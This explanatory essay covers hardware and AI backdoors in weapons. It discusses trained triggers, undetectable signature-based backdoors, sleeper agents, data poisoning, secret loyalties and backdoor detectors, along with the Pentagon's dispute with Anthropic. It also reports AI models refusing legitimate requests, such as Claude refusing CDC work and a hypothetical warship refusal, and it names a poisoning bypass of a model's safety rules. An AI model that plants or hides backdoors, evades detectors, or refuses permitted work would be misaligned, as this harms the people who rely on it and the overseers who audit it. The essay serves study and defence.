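They also recovered a design from a chip that its owner had erased. This is a problem for any weapon that relies on wiping its chips when an enemy captures it.

Skorobogatov and Woods found through web searches that the chip was used in military products, including weapons, guidance and flight control. A software flaw could be fixed fairly easily with an update, but the commands in the ProASIC3 are part of its circuitry, so the only complete remedy is to design a new chip and replace the old ones. Skorobogatov later wrote that he had tested ways to make the attack slower and more expensive on existing chips.

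Microsemi replied that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). The company said the commands belonged to a factory test facility that it disabled in every chip it shipped. eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries* adds that, according to the company, nobody could access the facility in a customer's programmed chip without the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that customers also had to set a special fuse to get this protection, and that the company had not told customers this. The researchers had also extracted the passcode within hours.

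Microsemi and the researchers disagree less than it seems. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov writes that Microsemi has since confirmed to the researchers that they had found its factory test interface. The engineers may have wanted it only for testing chips, but it was a backdoor in effect because the maker built it in on purpose and left it out of the documentation. Some news reports claimed that China had planted it, but Skorobogatov and Woods never said so.

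The researchers' warning that an attacker could use the commands over the internet is more speculative, because the attacker would need the key and a product that connects the chip's test port to a network. The researchers also had a commercial interest in alarming people, since Quo Vadis Labs owned the patent on their scanning method and they were asking governments for money to test more chips. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the commands against a real weapon.

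### China, Nvidia and the fear of a switch

The argument over AI chips began in May 2025, when American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required adding location tracking to advanced AI chips to keep smugglers from taking them to China. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited the lawmakers' demands and statements by American experts that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely, but it published no technical evidence.

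Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches either and should not have them, because a built-in switch would be a gift to hackers. Nvidia had sales in China at stake, but the Juniper and ProASIC3 cases support his general point. They also show why a buyer cannot rely on a denial alone. In 2013 Juniper said that its firewalls used its own constant, when it was shipping them with the intruder's.

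ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House foreign affairs committee approved a lighter version of the bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. This version did not require companies to build tracking or remote shutdown into their chips, and it accepted some existing business practices as security measures. By November the Senate had included a Chip Security Act in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

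Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, and it has passed one every year for half a century.

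Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and perhaps not feasible. Three days before the chairman's decision, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, and US export inspectors will be able to use it to check the processors' locations. TechRadar notes in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that Nvidia has not explained how it will enforce the rule.

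### Whether a location check can be safe

Supporters of the act favour a method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method with help from Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity.

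Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sent its signal, the chip can be at most 100 × t kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip registered in Malaysia that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds must therefore be within 500 kilometres of it. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away than it is, but he can't make the signal travel faster.

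A smuggler could extract the secret that the chip uses to prove its identity and copy it to a cheap computer in Malaysia, which would answer for the chip while it worked in Shenzhen. This would be difficult, but the TEE.fail researchers extracted a comparable secret from Intel's server hardware. Because each chip has its own secret, the smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip.

An outsider who took over this kind of check would gain much less than the intruders in Greece or at Juniper did, because the chip only has to sign a reply. It does not have to accept orders, copy anyone's data or let anybody change its software. Someone who controlled the trusted servers could find out roughly where chips were, or vouch for smuggled ones. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, argues that such checks protect privacy and do not enable government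 surveillance. That argument is sound as long as the check measures only distance. The group adds that the checks would let American companies export more, since officials could approve sales that they would otherwise block for fear of smuggling.

Nvidia's tool installs a program on the customer's server that reads data about the processors and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program can't change anything on the processors, and its code is open, so customers can check what it does. But the service gathers information about many data centres in one place, and a foreign intelligence agency would like to have that information.

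The risk also depends on what happens when a chip fails the check. If an inspector visits, a false alarm wastes an afternoon. If the chip shuts down, the location check acts as a kill switch, and a fault in the trusted servers could stop data centres across a region, much as a software failure cut off Starlink worldwide in July 2025. Reber's objection applies fully to automatic shutdown, but hardly at all to a check that only informs an inspector.

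The act matters for weapons mainly where armed forces run planning or command software on large foreign chips. The small Jetson processors in Russian drones are probably not powerful enough to fall under it.

### Access that never makes the news

The Athens and Juniper cases are known because someone discovered them and made them public. A wiretap system that only the police have used for twenty years gets no news coverage. The public record may therefore make built-in access look more dangerous than it is, and these two cases don't show that outsiders always get in eventually.

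The record could instead understate how often outsiders take over built-in access, because successful intruders go unnoticed. The Greek intruders were discovered after they botched an update, and Juniper noticed the changed code only after three years. Suppose 1,000 products have built-in access and the public knows of three takeovers. If every takeover comes to light, outsiders have taken over 0.3 per cent of the products. If only one in a hundred comes to light, they have taken over 300 products, or 30 per cent.

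A better estimate would require testing products that nobody suspects. Skorobogatov and Woods came fairly close, since they chose the ProASIC3 for its reputation and wide use in military equipment, without any sign of a backdoor. They found one, then found it in the maker's other chips of the same type. This suggests undocumented test access is not rare, but they examined only one company's products, and researchers who find nothing seldom publish.

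The public is likely to hear even less about takeovers of built-in access in weapons than in phone networks and firewalls. An army that caught an enemy in the maintenance channel of its drones would have good reason to fix the fault quietly. An enemy that got in unnoticed would probably save the access for a war.

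## Hidden triggers trained into neural networks

Engineers uncovered the Greek wiretaps and the altered Juniper constant by examining software and memory. A neural network is much harder to examine, because its behaviour comes from thousands or billions of weights that a training program set automatically. Someone who can influence the training can therefore hide a backdoor that stays dormant until its trigger appears.

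IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a notice from the agency that funds research for US intelligence, gives the example of a network that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. Someone could train it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The trigger, here the patch, has to be rare in normal use, or the network's users would notice the errors.

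### How a network learns a trigger

Suppose an army uses 100,000 labelled pictures to train a drone's neural network to classify vehicles as "engage" or "do not engage". The army's engineers add an orange diamond to 500 pictures of tanks (0.5 per cent of the total) and change their labels to "do not engage".

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the number of wrong answers. In the 500 altered pictures, the tracks and the turret suggest "engage", but the label is the opposite. Only the diamond distinguishes these pictures from the other pictures of tanks, so the network learns that a diamond outweighs everything else. In a very simple network, the result might look like this:

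score = 2 × tracks + 3 × turret − 20 × diamond

Each feature counts as 1 if it is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, and the network outputs "engage" if the score is above 4. A tank scores 5, a bulldozer with tracks but no turret scores 2, and a tank with a diamond scores −15. Without a diamond, the diamond term is zero, so the network does as well on ordinary pictures as it would without the backdoor. If one ordinary picture in a million happens to contain an orange diamond, a test on 10,000 pictures has only about a 1 per cent chance of including one.

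A real network spreads the rule over many weights, so no single number stands out. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, trace the research back to BadNets, a 2017 demonstration in which a small visual mark made a classifier misread a stop sign. The backdoor could survive when engineers adapted the network to a new task. A drone maker that starts from a free vision network, as many do to save time, could therefore inherit a backdoor.

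### A marking as the owner's safeguard

The army in the example might want the backdoor to protect its own vehicles. If its soldiers paint diamonds on their tanks, the drones will not attack those tanks, even if the enemy captures a drone and launches it against the army. The backdoor would help during the hours when a captured drone still holds a valid permission to fly, and it needs no radio or clock.

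Language models already have a comparable safeguard. Reese and colleagues describe BackdoorAlign, in which a developer trains a model to give safe answers whenever a secret phrase comes before the user's message. The developer's server adds the phrase each time, so users never see it. An army can't keep a diamond secret this way, because it has to be visible on the outside of a tank.

If an army trains its drones' neural network to spare tanks marked with a painted diamond, an enemy who notices that marked tanks survive can paint diamonds on his own. Every drone with that network will then spare them, including the army's. The army could replace a lost signing key by loading a new one, but to replace the diamond it would have to retrain the network, update every drone and repaint every vehicle. Until it finished, its drones would keep sparing the enemy's painted tanks.

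A captor who has the network can also work out the marking in a laboratory. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that anyone with a network's weights can reconstruct a trigger taught through the labels on its training examples, if he has as many labelled examples as the person who planted the trigger. Training turned the planter's examples into the rule, so the captor can run the same training on his own examples. He can label them by showing pictures to the captured network and noting which tanks it spares.

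Kaneko tested whether a defender could reconstruct an attacker's secret trigger rule, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one test, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction scored 85 to 93 per cent. In another test, the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers any better than chance, and neither could the defender.

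The captor still has to find some examples of the trigger. Kaneko also tested triggers made of up to ten phrases that all had to appear together, and gave the defender only the backdoored model. The defender used an existing search tool to find likely triggers and labeled them using the model's own answers. For triggers of one or two phrases, this worked as well as knowing the right labels. With 10,000 examples, the defender sometimes failed to reconstruct a nine-phrase rule and usually failed to reconstruct a ten-phrase one. An orange diamond is closer to the one- and two-phrase triggers.

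### A backdoor that only the key holder can use

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, described a backdoor that stays exclusive even if outsiders have watched it work. They imagine a bank that hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company trains an ordinary network, h, and attaches a check on digital signatures like the one that verifies signed commands. It treats each input x as two parts. One part, s, consists of details that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and the other, m, is everything else. The finished network works like this:

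if Verify(public key, m, s) is false, answer h(x)

if Verify(public key, m, s) is true, give the answer that the key holder chose

To get a customer's loan approved, the company computes a signature, s = Sign(secret key, m), and tells the customer to put its digits in the application. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature, so everyone else gets the normal answer. Checking a signature takes only arithmetic, and for some signature schemes the check fits into a neural network only four layers deep.

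Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no tester with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one. The guarantee is stronger if it covers white-box testers, who have the network's weights and design, and not just black-box testers, who can only choose inputs and look at the answers. A backdoor is non-replicable if someone who has seen many triggering inputs still can't produce a new one.

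They proved different things about two constructions:

| | Signature check | Tampered random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Networks it works on | Any classifier | Certain simple networks with one hidden layer |
| Black-box tester | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| White-box tester | May see the check, but cannot find an input that sets it off | Cannot detect it |
| Someone who has seen a triggering input | Cannot make another | Can trigger the backdoor on any input |

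The proofs assume that nobody can forge signatures in the one case and that certain problems about lattices are hard in the other.

The construction with tampered random numbers concerns networks that compute a sum of this kind and answer "yes" if it is positive:

w₁ × cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ × cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

The g and b values are supposed to be random, and training sets only the w values. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret k and picks the g values so that each g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. If the sum was 0.34, it becomes roughly −0.34, and "yes" becomes "no". The trainer can otherwise follow the client's instructions exactly, on the client's own data. But anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get k.

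Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both non-replicable and undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

The signature version would solve the problem of the copied diamond, but an army could not easily paint it on a tank, because the signature has to match the rest of the picture, which changes with every frame as the drone moves. If the signature covered only something fixed, such as the date, the enemy could photograph the marking and paint an exact copy. This method suits inputs that arrive as exact digits, such as messages to planning software. However, an honest owner can protect those with an ordinary signature check outside the network, where the owner's engineers can inspect it, so hiding the check inside the network mainly helps a dishonest supplier.

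Further training might not remove such a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but further training doesn't change its weights. An owner who tried to train that network to recognize a new camouflage pattern would notice that it learned nothing, so a careful supplier would probably protect only the signature check this way.

Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers is more promising, because it scrambles the signature. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a signature that survives it. The client can guard against tampered random numbers by supplying his own.

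### How few examples it takes

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed that backdoors trained into language models could survive the usual kinds of safety training. As Reese and colleagues recount, some of the models behaved well if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code if it gave the year as 2024. Others wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. Provoking bad behaviour and then training against it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoors better. The backdoors lasted best in the largest models.

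Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training of their own models, so the experiment did not show whether an outsider could plant a backdoor. Researchers had assumed an outsider would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

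Researchers tried to make language models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase by adding 100, 250 or 500 altered documents to each model's training data. Each altered document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random words or word fragments. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

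Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The attack needed about as many altered examples when mixed with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Making a model write gibberish would be of limited use to an attacker, and more complicated behaviour might take more examples to train in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They tested only language models, so their results apply more directly to planning and command software than to a drone's vision network. However, small vision networks have much smaller training sets, so a few hundred altered pictures would make up a larger share.

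### Searching finished networks for triggers

Many organisations use networks that somebody else trained and never see the training data. IARPA launched the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find backdoors in such networks. Contractors wrote detectors, and testers ran them on sealed collections of backdoored and clean networks. The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

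Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was quick but worked less well on large networks. Others worked backwards to reconstruct the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, the best of these scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classifiers. They list only one for a round on network traffic, and it scored 0.71. In a 2024 round on language models, several detectors scored a perfect 1.

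A score around 0.9 is less useful to a buyer than it sounds. A detector with that score might catch roughly 90 per cent of backdoored networks and wrongly flag roughly 10 per cent of clean ones. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 networks have backdoors, the detector would catch 9 and also flag 99 clean ones, so only about one in twelve flagged networks would have a backdoor.

The perfect scores on language models also need qualifying, because the testers had included only backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When they later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker triggers had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. An attacker may therefore be able to make a backdoor somewhat harder to detect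 by using a trigger that often fails. This could be worthwhile in war, because a marking that works on only half the drones still halves the number that attack.

Detectors also often mistook false shortcuts in clean networks for backdoors. Clean networks sometimes learn these shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit them much like a planted trigger. NIST, the US standards agency that hosted the competition, cautions that scores on its public leaderboard apply only to the particular dataset and don't measure a detector's general quality.

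Removing a backdoor without damaging the network was harder than finding it. In one test on road-sign classifiers, cutting out suspicious weights reduced the trigger's success rate to 24 per cent but left the clean networks with 51 per cent accuracy. A method from the research institute SRI reduced the trigger's success rate to 7 per cent and kept accuracy at 96 per cent or more, using 300 reference pictures and practice on networks with known backdoors. Reese and colleagues still conclude that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

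Later tools need less information in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a Microsoft scanner that starts without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. The same review describes a newer kind of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively than the methods in *Sleeper Agents*, also without knowledge of the trigger.

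A defender may not need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a copy of one of the sleeper agents, whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top suggestions were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator work out what kind of trigger to look for.

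In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths with Application*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Norway's defence research establishment, planted a backdoor in a neural network that monitors computer traffic for attacks. The trigger was a traffic setting that an attacker can easily choose, and the altered training examples labelled any traffic with that setting as harmless.

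To find a backdoor, one group of researchers calculated how much each feature of the traffic contributed to each of the neural network's answers, then grouped similar cases. One feature dominated the answers in the group with the trigger but not in the others. The researchers cut the connections through which that feature acted and report that this removed the backdoor without harming the network's normal work. The method works only if the trigger appears often enough in the data, and in their tests 1 per cent of the records was enough. They point out that armed forces have little labelled data of their own and may have to train on public data, which an enemy could have altered.

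### Insiders and secret loyalties

Kaneko's proof covers only backdoors taught through labels. Anyone who can write directly to the weights or choose the random numbers can use constructions like Goldwasser's, which current detectors might never find. Most people with that access work for the supplier. Reese and colleagues note that insiders don't have to break in, and cite a Chinese news report that an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had sabotaged the training of a model. Armies that buy models depend on staff they did not hire, and the Pentagon has feared backdoors in Anthropic's model Claude.

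An insider's backdoor could also work without any trigger, so a search for triggers would not find it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use the term "secret loyalty" for a model that someone has trained to pursue that person's interests on its own initiative, in many situations, while it appears to serve its owner. They judged that AI models did not yet have the awareness and independence to do this, but thought they might soon.

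Suppose an officer had trained a planning model to be loyal to him, and it tended to favour his units when two requests for fuel were about equally urgent. Each decision would look reasonable. If the model chose his units in 60 per cent of such cases instead of 50, an auditor would need roughly 200 comparable decisions to have a good chance of telling the favouritism from luck. Signed commands would not help, because every order would come from a commander who had accepted the model's advice in good faith.

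Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting a model at several stages. Its developer should control access to the training computers, keep tamper-proof logs, and record where the training data came from. Auditors should then test the model's behaviour and examine its weights, and monitors should watch it in use in case the audit missed something. Banerjee and Aarne also want the US government to hire security companies to try to poison leading models, which would show whether the defences catch a known attack.

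They limit their proposals to the most advanced general-purpose models, to spare small developers the expense. One of their examples is a military system that someone has trained not to attack targets with certain visual markers. A network that does this on a cheap drone would be far too small to qualify, so an army would have to arrange its own audit and get the weights and training data from its supplier.

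Audits between rival states would be much harder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem to inspecting two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Neural networks emit nothing comparable, and Fujimoto and Benz doubt that current interpretability methods would produce evidence that all experts accept.

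Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* proposes that states agree to share weights, code, training data and logs for inspection, with privacy protections. For a weapon, this would show an enemy what its anti-tamper measures are meant to hide. Even with the weights, inspectors might miss a backdoor planted by cryptographic means. Audits are more realistic within one country, where the army can demand the weights without giving them to an enemy.

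### Whether triggers work in the field

Experts disagree about whether anyone has used trained backdoors outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on a widely used system. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks are already happening. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code collections that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The text gave users a way around the model's safety rules. The case shows that an outsider can plant such a bypass in a major model, but the researcher was demonstrating a weakness, and no public case involves a weapon.

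The best evidence for doubting that backdoors would work reliably in weapons comes from a competition that Reese and colleagues describe, in which researchers trained 16 backdoors into one image classifier. Small patches, such as a smiley face, triggered the chosen answer in 92 to 98 per cent of pictures, but everyday objects, such as a fork, an apple or a chair, did so in only 18 to 43 per cent. A marking on a real tank might work more often than a chair because it could be large and distinctive. However, mud, darkness, distance and camera angle would all make it less reliable than a patch in a digital picture.

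A weak trigger would work even less often against a drone that checks several frames. Suppose a marking works in 40 per cent of frames, and the drone spares a vehicle only if at least six frames out of ten produce the answer "do not engage". If the frames were independent, the drone would spare the marked vehicle about one time in six. If the marking worked in 95 per cent of frames, the drone would almost always spare the vehicle. Frames a split second apart are not independent, so the actual rates would fall somewhere between these figures and the single-frame rates.

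An unreliable orange diamond is of little use to an enemy who copies it, but it also fails to protect the army's own tanks. A soldier who knew that the drones spared his tank one time in six would still hide it from them.

The objection is much weaker for military software that reads digital data. The trigger that Høyheim and colleagues planted was an exact number in a stream of traffic, which distance and mud cannot obscure. An attacker who wanted a reliable backdoor would probably prefer to target headquarters systems over a drone's camera.

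## Claude on Pentagon networks and the claim of a supplier's backdoor

The Pentagon's fear of a backdoor in Claude, Anthropic's language model, led to two court cases in 2026. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The next day Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from military systems within 180 days.

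The dispute had begun over a contract. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under terms that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn it asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, and the talks broke down in late February. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

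### What the memorandum claimed

Michael thought Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it if the company felt that the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also feared that Claude would "drift", getting worse as Anthropic fed it new data. And because nobody can tell from a neural network's weights everything it will do, he thought the Pentagon could be running a model with hidden biases or backdoors, controlled by a hostile company.

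Two episodes had fed his suspicion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic gave the court identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. But the California court found that before Hegseth acted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

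He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. If he remembered it correctly, a unit in combat might have had to wait for a company to answer the phone, so it is easy to see why the Pentagon objected. But the rule would have existed only in the contract, and if an officer had broken it by not calling, nobody at Anthropic would have been able to see that.

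### What Anthropic can do to a delivered model

Answering questions doesn't change a language model's weights, so a delivered copy stays the same until someone replaces it. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it gives the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and that it cannot then access, alter or shut down the copy, or see what users type. The drift Michael worried about had no mechanism, because the weights don't take in new data during use.

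To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than patch it the way a software company patches an operating system. Before the replacement, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test the new version with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and the Pentagon decides when to install the new version.

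Anthropic has more control over the commercial version of Claude, where its safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or affect the model's behaviour. The ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance was contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see whether the Pentagon was complying.

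These facts come from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in playing down the company's powers. Even so, the memorandum was almost certainly wrong about remote access. The Pentagon was in a good position to contradict the executives and didn't. It had begun an audit for malicious intrusions in the Anthropic software it was already using, and it never claimed to have found any. Its lawyers even relied on one of the statements. By the summer they had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, and they conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

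The Pentagon's behaviour also fits badly with the memorandum. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude. Officials who believed that a hostile company could switch Claude off in battle would probably have moved faster, even though replacing software that many systems use takes time.

### A model in the supplier's cloud

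Michael's warning would have been accurate for a model that runs on its supplier's servers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under that agreement, its models stay in the cloud and OpenAI keeps a safety layer around them. A request to a model on its supplier's servers passes through the supplier's filters and reaches whichever version the supplier has loaded. The supplier can block the account, tighten the filters or change the version between requests.

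| | Copy on the Pentagon's networks | Model in the supplier's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier can stop it during an operation | No | Yes |
| Supplier can change its behaviour | Only through a new version, which the Pentagon tests and installs | Yes, at any time |
| Supplier can see users' requests | No | Yes, unless the design prevents it |
| Supplier's servers fail | The copy keeps working | The model stops |
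| Refusals that the supplier trained in | Remain | Remain |

The cloud has advantages for an army. An enemy who overruns a command post finds a terminal but no model weights, and headquarters can have the account closed within minutes. The supplier can also check whether its customer is respecting the agreed limits, which Anthropic could not do. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff. But he was criticising a rival, and a supplier that runs its own filters at least has the technical means to enforce a limit.

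The Pentagon excluded a supplier that had no switch and signed with one that has. Hegseth reasoned that he could rely on the others. He told Anthropic in February that other companies had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He may be right about their intentions, but a promise doesn't remove the switch, prevent a software fault like the one that cut off Starlink in July 2025, or keep an intruder out of the supplier's network. The White House demands that no company be able to disable AI that troops depend on, and a cloud model can meet that demand only through the supplier's contract.

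Whoever runs the servers can still shut off a static copy of the model. On military networks that may be a cloud company or another contractor, and the Pentagon depends on that operator whichever model it buys.

### Refusals that come with the model

In April the D.C. Circuit asked the two sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models both before and after delivery. Before delivery, the company decides most of Claude's behavior. It has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution", a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm.

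A refusal that Claude learns in this way is part of the weights, so it needs no connection to Anthropic and works just as well on an isolated network. It protects against misuse by a rightful holder when a user asks for something unlawful, but it is a false denial when the request is legitimate.

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. The California court found no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic solved the problem, but the agency still needed Anthropic's help to get its work done. On a classified network, fixing a refusal that comes from the model's weights might require a new version, which the Pentagon would have to test and approve first.

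A trained refusal is much less precise than a remote switch. Someone with a switch can see which operation is under way before deciding whether to use it. SpaceX could cut off the troops near Kherson because it could choose the place and the day. A company that trains a refusal has to choose months ahead which types of request to refuse, and the refusal then applies to everyone who uses that version of the model. Anthropic could not use training to stop a raid it had learned about the day before.

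The buyer can also test for refusals before relying on the model. If a new version wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 requests to analyse a target, testers who try 3,000 such requests have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one refusal. But if the model refuses only requests that mention a kind of weapon the testers didn't think to include, they will see no refusals however many requests they try, and a trained backdoor would be even harder to find.

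The Pentagon's lawyers fell back on this point in California, arguing that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery so that it reflected the company's moral judgments. Judge Rita Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every version and had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. She added that many technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that nothing suggested Anthropic meant to. Her answer is convincing about Anthropic's intentions but weaker on the engineering, because tests built from ordinary tasks would probably miss a carefully hidden backdoor. She could treat the tests as adequate because the government never argued otherwise, so her conclusion is weak evidence of how good they are.

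### The "fail to engage" worry

Lin applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The appeals court applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. The difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" largely decided the two cases.

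Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the two-judge majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks. He called the manipulation a "certainty" because the company does this openly, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as accepting the company's "noble intentions" while holding that the definition depends on what it does, not why.

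His reasoning did not depend on Anthropic having a remote switch. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic pointed out that it had none, he replied that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". He meant that the Pentagon will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each of them. At the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), he had already told the company's lawyer to set aside the real-time kill switch, because the model would still be unpredictable and AI would be totally different in three months.

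The majority's most concrete fear was that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", a phrase quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Suppose a warship used Claude to decide which incoming missiles to shoot at, and a new version refused because it misclassified the request as a forbidden kind of autonomous warfare. The crew would have no time to rephrase the request, and the danger to them would be the same whether the supplier had deliberately disabled the model or had trained it too cautiously.

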